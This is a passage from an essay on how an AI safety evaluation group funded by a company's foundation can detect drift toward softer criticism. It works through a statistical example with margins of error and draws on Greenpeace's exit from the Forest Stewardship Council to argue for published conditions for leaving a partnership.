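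Of the five groups, those open to partnerships became friendlier to companies over the period, while those that refused them became more hostile. This would be expected if partnerships soften a group's language, but the study cannot show that they do. A group that already thinks better of business is more likely to accept a partnership, and with only five groups, one group's unusual history can affect the whole result. Dzhengiz and colleagues also point out that failed projects can make a group more hostile. Word counts can mislead, since a press release about an oil spill will sound negative even if it praises the company's response.

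An AI safety group could run similar software on its own statements, but the study pooled 16 years of text and hundreds of companies. A small group studying one funder has far less data.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2027 Fernhill collects its public statements about Company A from the year before and the year after the company's foundation agreed to the grant, and marks each one as critical or not. It does the same for its statements about similar companies that give it nothing.

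| Statements about | Critical before the grant | Critical after the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | Down 15 points |
| Similar companies | 14 of 50 (28%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | Down 2 points |

Criticism of Company A has halved, which looks bad, but some of the fall may have nothing to do with the grant. A year with fewer accidents, for example, would lead to less criticism of every company. Subtracting the similar companies' 2-point fall from Company A's 15-point fall allows for this and leaves a relative fall of 13 percentage points.

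To find out how much of this could be chance, Fernhill needs a margin of error. The variance of a share p among n statements is p(1 − p)/n. For Company A, this is 0.3 × 0.7/40, or 0.0053, before the grant and 0.0032 after it. For the similar companies, it is 0.0040 and 0.0038. The four variances add up to about 0.0163, and the square root of that is 0.128. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

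The true change could therefore be anything from a relative fall of 38 points to a relative rise of 12. That range includes serious drift, no drift, and a slightly harsher tone toward Company A, so the counts don't support a claim by Fernhill that there was no drift or a claim by a critic that the grant bought its silence.

More data would help, but Fernhill is unlikely to get enough. To shrink the margin to 13 points, it would need nearly four times as many statements about Company A, or roughly 150 in each period. At 40 a year, that would take almost four years on each side of the grant, by which time the staff, the models and the company would all have changed. The true margin is also probably wider than 25 points, because the formula treats every statement as a separate decision, when six posts about one incident are closer to a single decision.

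Fernhill should use the counts to decide where to look, and then read the statements. It could compare what it said about incidents at Company A with what it said about similar ones elsewhere. If it criticized two other companies for late incident reports but excused Company A for the same thing, that would be stronger evidence than the 13 points. It could also remove the company names from the statements and ask two outsiders to judge how harsh each one is. Comparing early drafts with the published versions would show whether editing tends to remove criticism of Company A. Company A may also have behaved better, in which case Fernhill should be able to say what improved.

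Regulators and journalists can check for some changes in position if a group keeps its old statements online with their dates. They cannot see the group's drafts or the subjects it dropped, so the group should let someone without ties to its funders examine those every year or two.

### Setting conditions for leaving in advance

A group that finds its positions have drifted, or whose partner breaks a promise, must decide whether to stay. This is hardest when the group depends on the partner, so it should set its conditions for leaving before the work begins. May argued that groups should publish such conditions, and complained that "we don't hear enough stories about NGOs walking away". When Sky ran a paper company's advertisements while raising money for WWF's rainforest work, May thought either the advertisements or the partnership should have ended. A published condition would have simplified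 WWF's decision and warned Sky in advance.

Greenpeace International's departure from the Forest Stewardship Council shows how long the decision to leave can take without one. The council, which certifies timber and paper from well-managed forests, gives environmental, social and business members equal voting power. Greenpeace helped found it in 1993 and criticized its weaker certificates for years while remaining a member. In March 2018 Greenpeace International announced it would not renew its membership. It still thought the council's system could work where certifiers applied it properly, but no longer trusted it to protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak governance.

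Staying had let Greenpeace vote on the council's rules and press for better ones, so the long wait was not necessarily a mistake. But companies that sold certified wood could meanwhile point to Greenpeace's membership as a sign of quality. It isn't clear that Greenpeace had ever set a condition or a date for leaving. If it had, the council would have known what it had to fix, and outsiders could have judged whether Greenpeace was patient or just reluctant to leave. Greenpeace also had an easier choice than many AI evaluators will have, because it lost a vote and some influence by leaving, but no income.

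Fernhill could publish conditions like these for its work with Company A:

| If this happens | Fernhill will |
|---|---|
| Company A tries to block or change a finding | Leave, and publish its findings to date |
| Company A withholds promised access for more than 30 days | Suspend the work and publish the list of refused requests |
| Company A claims Fernhill's approval before the report is out | Correct the claim in public, and leave if Company A repeats it |
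| Outside readers find softer treatment of Company A two years in a row | Take no more money from Company A's foundation |

The last condition concerns Fernhill's own conduct, since Company A may have done nothing wrong. Taking no more money does not require Fernhill to stop testing Company A's models, and the public might very much want that testing to continue.

Directors with no ties to Company A should decide whether an event meets a condition for leaving. They may sometimes have good reasons to stay anyway, for example if access problems come from a security breach that the company is fixing. If they stay, they should publish their reasons and a new deadline, and ask an outsider to review the decision before extending it again. WWF's timber network kept moving its deadlines, and each extension made the next one easier to grant.

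A group with branches should also say which branches a departure covers. Some national Greenpeace offices kept their own memberships in the Forest Stewardship Council after Greenpeace International left. They may have had good reasons, since certification works better in some countries than in others, but the council could still count parts of Greenpeace among its members.
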